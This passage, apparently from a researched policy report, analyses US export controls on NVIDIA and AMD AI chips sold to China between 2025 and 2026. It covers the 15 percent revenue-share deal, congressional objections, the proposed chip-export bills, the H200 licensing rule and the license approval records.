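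The government therefore kept the April requirement in July 2025 but applied it more leniently. It could still refuse later applications, or attach conditions, without writing a new rule.

### The 15 percent share

On August 11, Trump confirmed that NVIDIA and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and MI308 in China. He called the H20 "obsolete" and said he had first asked for 20 percent, but Huang had bargained him down. Unlike the reports about the Mar-a-Lago dinner, his account is direct evidence that Huang negotiated with him over the terms of export licenses.

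Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, for two main reasons. First, the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied this ban to a harbour charge based on the value of exporters' cargo, because the amount did not reflect the harbour services they used. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods and pays for no service. Second, the Export Control Reform Act prohibits the government from charging fees for processing license applications.

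The companies' agreement to pay is a weak reason to call the share a bargain and not a tax if the government would have refused the licenses without the payment. A court challenge was unlikely, though, because the companies with the clearest grounds to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses. There was also a policy objection that a payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous export safer, so the arrangement suggested that companies could pay to get around security controls.

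NVIDIA told investors that, by the end of August, the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. Su said in December that AMD was prepared to pay. A 15 percent share of the licensed sales would give the government about $58 million from AMD and $9 million from NVIDIA. For the later H200 sales, the government instead imposed a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the United States for inspection on their way to China. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

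### Beijing discourages purchases

NVIDIA's licensed sales were small because Chinese customers bought few chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over allegations that the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access or control, which NVIDIA denied. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended senior officials in Beijing and hardened their position.

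In April 2025, Chinese companies reportedly wanted at least $16 billion worth of H20 chips. In November, NVIDIA's CFO, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" that quarter, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

Critics of exports can take this as proof that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington did. Huang's supporters can reply that the April requirement had shown Chinese companies how suddenly the US could cut them off, which made Beijing's advice more persuasive than it had been in 2024. The sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because Chinese chips were also improving and the H20 was getting older. But they do suggest that licenses alone would not restore China's dependence on NVIDIA.

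AMD's larger sales are weak evidence of renewed demand, because Su told analysts in February 2026 that the chips had been ordered in early 2025. AMD expected to sell only about $100 million of MI308s to China in the following quarter. *AMD Returns to China, Reporting $390 Million in Q4 Revenue* (Sun, 2026) quotes Su as saying that AMD was "still waiting" in regard to the Chinese market's prospects after that.

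## How did Congress react to the requirement and to its relaxation?

Leading members of both parties had asked for controls on the H20 before the administration imposed them, and several of them protested when it agreed to grant licenses. Lawmakers who publicly took NVIDIA's or AMD's side are hard to find. But Congress left the decisions to the administration, and by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of the three main bills on chip exports that followed.

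### Pressure before April 2025

Members of Congress first asked for controls on the H20 after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. On January 30, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to National Security Adviser Mike Waltz. In their letter, reproduced in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025), they asked Waltz to consider controls on the H20 and similar chips and to crack down on chips designed for inference. They also wanted strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they acted against shipments to China.

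Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote, without giving a source, that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20. A paragraph later they said the same of the H800, which DeepSeek had reported using to train V3, the model on which it built R1. They had a stronger point about timing, because BIS had taken months to stop sales of the H800, and they wanted it to update its limits more often.

In a letter of February 3, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, to restrict the H20 and equivalent chips (Warren and Hawley, 2025). They argued that computing power for running models mattered at least as much as for training them, and that access to H20s would determine how quickly China could use AI in its military and surveillance. They also blamed chipmakers' lobbying for the delay in closing the H800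 loophole, and asked Lutnick how he would protect BIS from industry influence.

Warren wrote to Lutnick again on April 15, after NPR reported that the White House had put its H20 plans on hold. In this letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she added the economic argument that AI chips were scarce in the United States and that NVIDIA appeared to be using manufacturing capacity for Chinese orders at the expense of American startups. NVIDIA disclosed the license requirement the same day.

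### The DeepSeek report

On April 16, the House Select Committee on the CCP published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which recommended extending export controls to the H20 and other chips that perform well in inference or training. The government had imposed the H20 requirement a week earlier. Moolenaar later wrote that he had "strongly supported" the requirement.

The committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 NVIDIA chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), suggested that DeepSeek might have obtained them by circumventing export controls. The breakdown doesn't support that for most of the chips, because NVIDIA could sell H20s to China without a license until April 2025, H800s until October 2023 and A100s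 until 2022. The H100s are the hardest to explain without a breach, because that chip reached the market at about the time the first controls began.

The committee also cited Singapore's share of NVIDIA's reported revenue, which had risen sharply after the 2022 controls while China's had fallen. Yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of the company's revenue. This gap could mean that Chinese buyers were diverting chips, or that companies paid through offices in Singapore and took delivery elsewhere. NVIDIA gave the second explanation, saying that the products went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China. The committee also noted that Singapore had charged three people over exports of NVIDIA chips to DeepSeek. The charges are better evidence of smuggling than the revenue figures, but they don't show how many chips got through.

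According to Claims Journal (2025), Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent NVIDIA a separate letter asking about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and about who was ultimately using the chips. They gave the company until April 30 to answer.

### Objections to the July and August decisions

After NVIDIA announced in July that the government would grant licenses, Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on July 18 to ask how many H20s would go to China, who would receive them and what had changed since April. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he also argued that officials should judge the H20 by whether it was better than the chips Chinese firms could make in large numbers, rather than by how far it fell short of the best American ones.

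Moolenaar also repeated the supercomputer argument. He wrote that Tencent had "almost certainly" trained its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster above the legal threshold, which he put at roughly 4,550 H20s. That wording is too strong, because IFP, which he cited, based its inference about Tencent on the lower count of 2,703 chips.

Democrats objected to the chip sales and to how the administration had decided to allow them. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote on July 27 that they no longer trusted the administration to follow the evidence-based process that Congress had set in 2018. They warned that allies might doubt American sincerity about export controls if Washington used the controls as leverage (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). The next day, five Democratic senators wrote of their "grave concern" and called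 the decision an abrupt departure from the administration's own position in April (Senator Warner's office, 2025). Shaheen (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked what the administration had obtained from China in return.

Hawley, who had called for H20 restrictions in February, was milder. He said the decision was "not my favorite thing" and that if the government would not control chips, it would need controls on data centres in China. Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025) also reports that Lutnick defended the decision by saying the H20 had become NVIDIA's "fourth-best chip" and was comparable to the best that Huawei offered. Even if the two chips were comparable, Lutnick's defence did not address Moolenaar's point about numbers, because Huawei could make so few.

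In August, Moolenaar proposed an alternative in which BIS would set a moving threshold slightly above the capability of Chinese chips. The plan would also limit China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. BIS would not have to rewrite its rules whenever technology improved, but which chips could be exported would depend on how it measured capability. Huawei's Ascend 910C calculates faster than the H20 but has less memory bandwidth, so a threshold based on computing power alone could have allowed exports of the H20.

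Moolenaar questioned the legal basis of the plan to take 15 percent of the firms' revenue from licensed sales and warned that it would give the government a reason to approve sales that strengthened Chinese AI, as Axios' *Trump draws GOP criticism on Nvidia AI chip deal* (2025) reported. The Congressional Research Service noted former officials' concern that the United States, which had previously refused to negotiate export controls with China, was now trading them for concessions or revenue.

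### Three bills

Lawmakers tried to attach their main proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes.

| Bill | Main effect | Would it have covered the H20? | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get priority for advanced chips | Yes | Left out of the final 2026 NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips need a way to detect diversion | No, under the 2025 text | Part of negotiations on the 2027 NDAA |
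| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress can review and block sales | Yes | In the Senate version of the 2027 NDAA |

The GAIN AI Act reflected Warren's argument about scarce chips. It would have required companies to show that no American customers were waiting for advanced chips before exporting them to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bill's definition of an advanced chip included memory bandwidth, so it covered the H20. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final law that December. I doubt it would have stopped many H20 exports by itself, since few American companies wanted a chip with so little computing power. It could have had more effect by reserving the manufacturing capacity used to make the H20 for American orders.

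The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips that could reveal whether someone had diverted them. One option is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a signal. Another is a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman criticises audits because a buyer who expects them can move incriminating equipment first. The 2025 text covered chips under control-list entries such as 3A090, and NVIDIA had designed the H20 to fall outside that entry. The bill also would not stop a licensed sale to China, because a chip that stays with its approved buyer has not been diverted.

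The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a direct role in licensing. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 19, 2025, shortly after Trump agreed to allow H200 exports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the administration would have to notify Congress of any sale to an adversary of chips at least as capable as the H20. Lawmakers would have 30 days to review a sale and could try to block it, as they can with arms exports. The President could veto a resolution to block a sale, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers, but Congress would still know about the sale before the chips left.

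Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators still had to agree on a single text, which Rehman expected in December.

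NVIDIA lobbied against the export bills, according to crypto.news' *Congress advances AI chip export bills*. It had support from Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, whose *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged Congress in November to pass the defence bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry.

Other members focused on enforcement. Republican Jefferson Shreve and Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove backed the BIS STRENGTH Act, which would add expert staff to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Kamlager-Dove said that losing experienced specialists over the previous year had significantly weakened the agency's ability to administer export controls (Axios, *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026).

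### The H200 rule

While Congress debated these bills, the administration made it easier to export more powerful chips. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, with larger and faster memory. Unlike in April 2025, BIS published its memory-bandwidth limit.

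Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that applicants must show that their exports to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Exporters must also certify that the chips will not serve military users. The condition on manufacturing capacity reflects a concern similar to the one behind the GAIN AI Act.

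Moolenaar doubted that any exporter could honestly make that promise. In a letter of January 28, he described internal NVIDIA records about DeepSeek that his committee had obtained (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). They showed that NVIDIA staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently on H800s. NVIDIA had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, and Moolenaar acknowledged that nothing public at the time suggested otherwise. Researchers later found Chinese military procurement documents that mentioned DeepSeek's models. Moolenaar wanted the rule strictly enforced, even if that ended H200 exports to China.

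His example shows how little a seller may know about how its chips will eventually be used. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese military uses the chips themselves, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and the military could use them without DeepSeek giving it access to any NVIDIA hardware.

### What the license records showed

In March 2026, Warren and Meeks reviewed the first H200 license and said it risked harming national security. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026), disclosure restrictions prevented them from giving details.

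Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "very few" H200s had gone to China and that his department had given Congress a confidential list of applications. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) also describes an angry exchange between Kessler and a Republican, Bill Huizenga, about chips that Chinese firms had obtained through subsidiaries abroad. Moolenaar had praised the administration in June for closing that loophole. Huizenga objected that the administration's guidance appeared to let the firms keep any of NVIDIA's more advanced Blackwell chips they already had.

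On November 19, Mast used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish license records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to export about 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. Some applications for the rest may still have been pending rather than refused. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have the computing power of about 5.9 million H20s, more than four times the number Chinese firms had reportedly ordered by April 2025.

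The House Foreign Affairs Committee highlighted approvals for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). AsiaOne reported that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China (*US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026).

| Buyer on the Pentagon's list | Chips approved |
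|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Together these make up 31 percent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. McGuire described the chips as shipped, but the records show only that they were approved. The department replied that its January rule added significant security requirements.

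Exports were much smaller than the approvals allowed, though they grew after Kessler's testimony. NVIDIA had $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026. At an assumed price of $25,000 per H200, that is about 96,000 chips, equal to 11 percent of the number approved by May. In November, NVIDIA said it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China" despite receiving some licenses.
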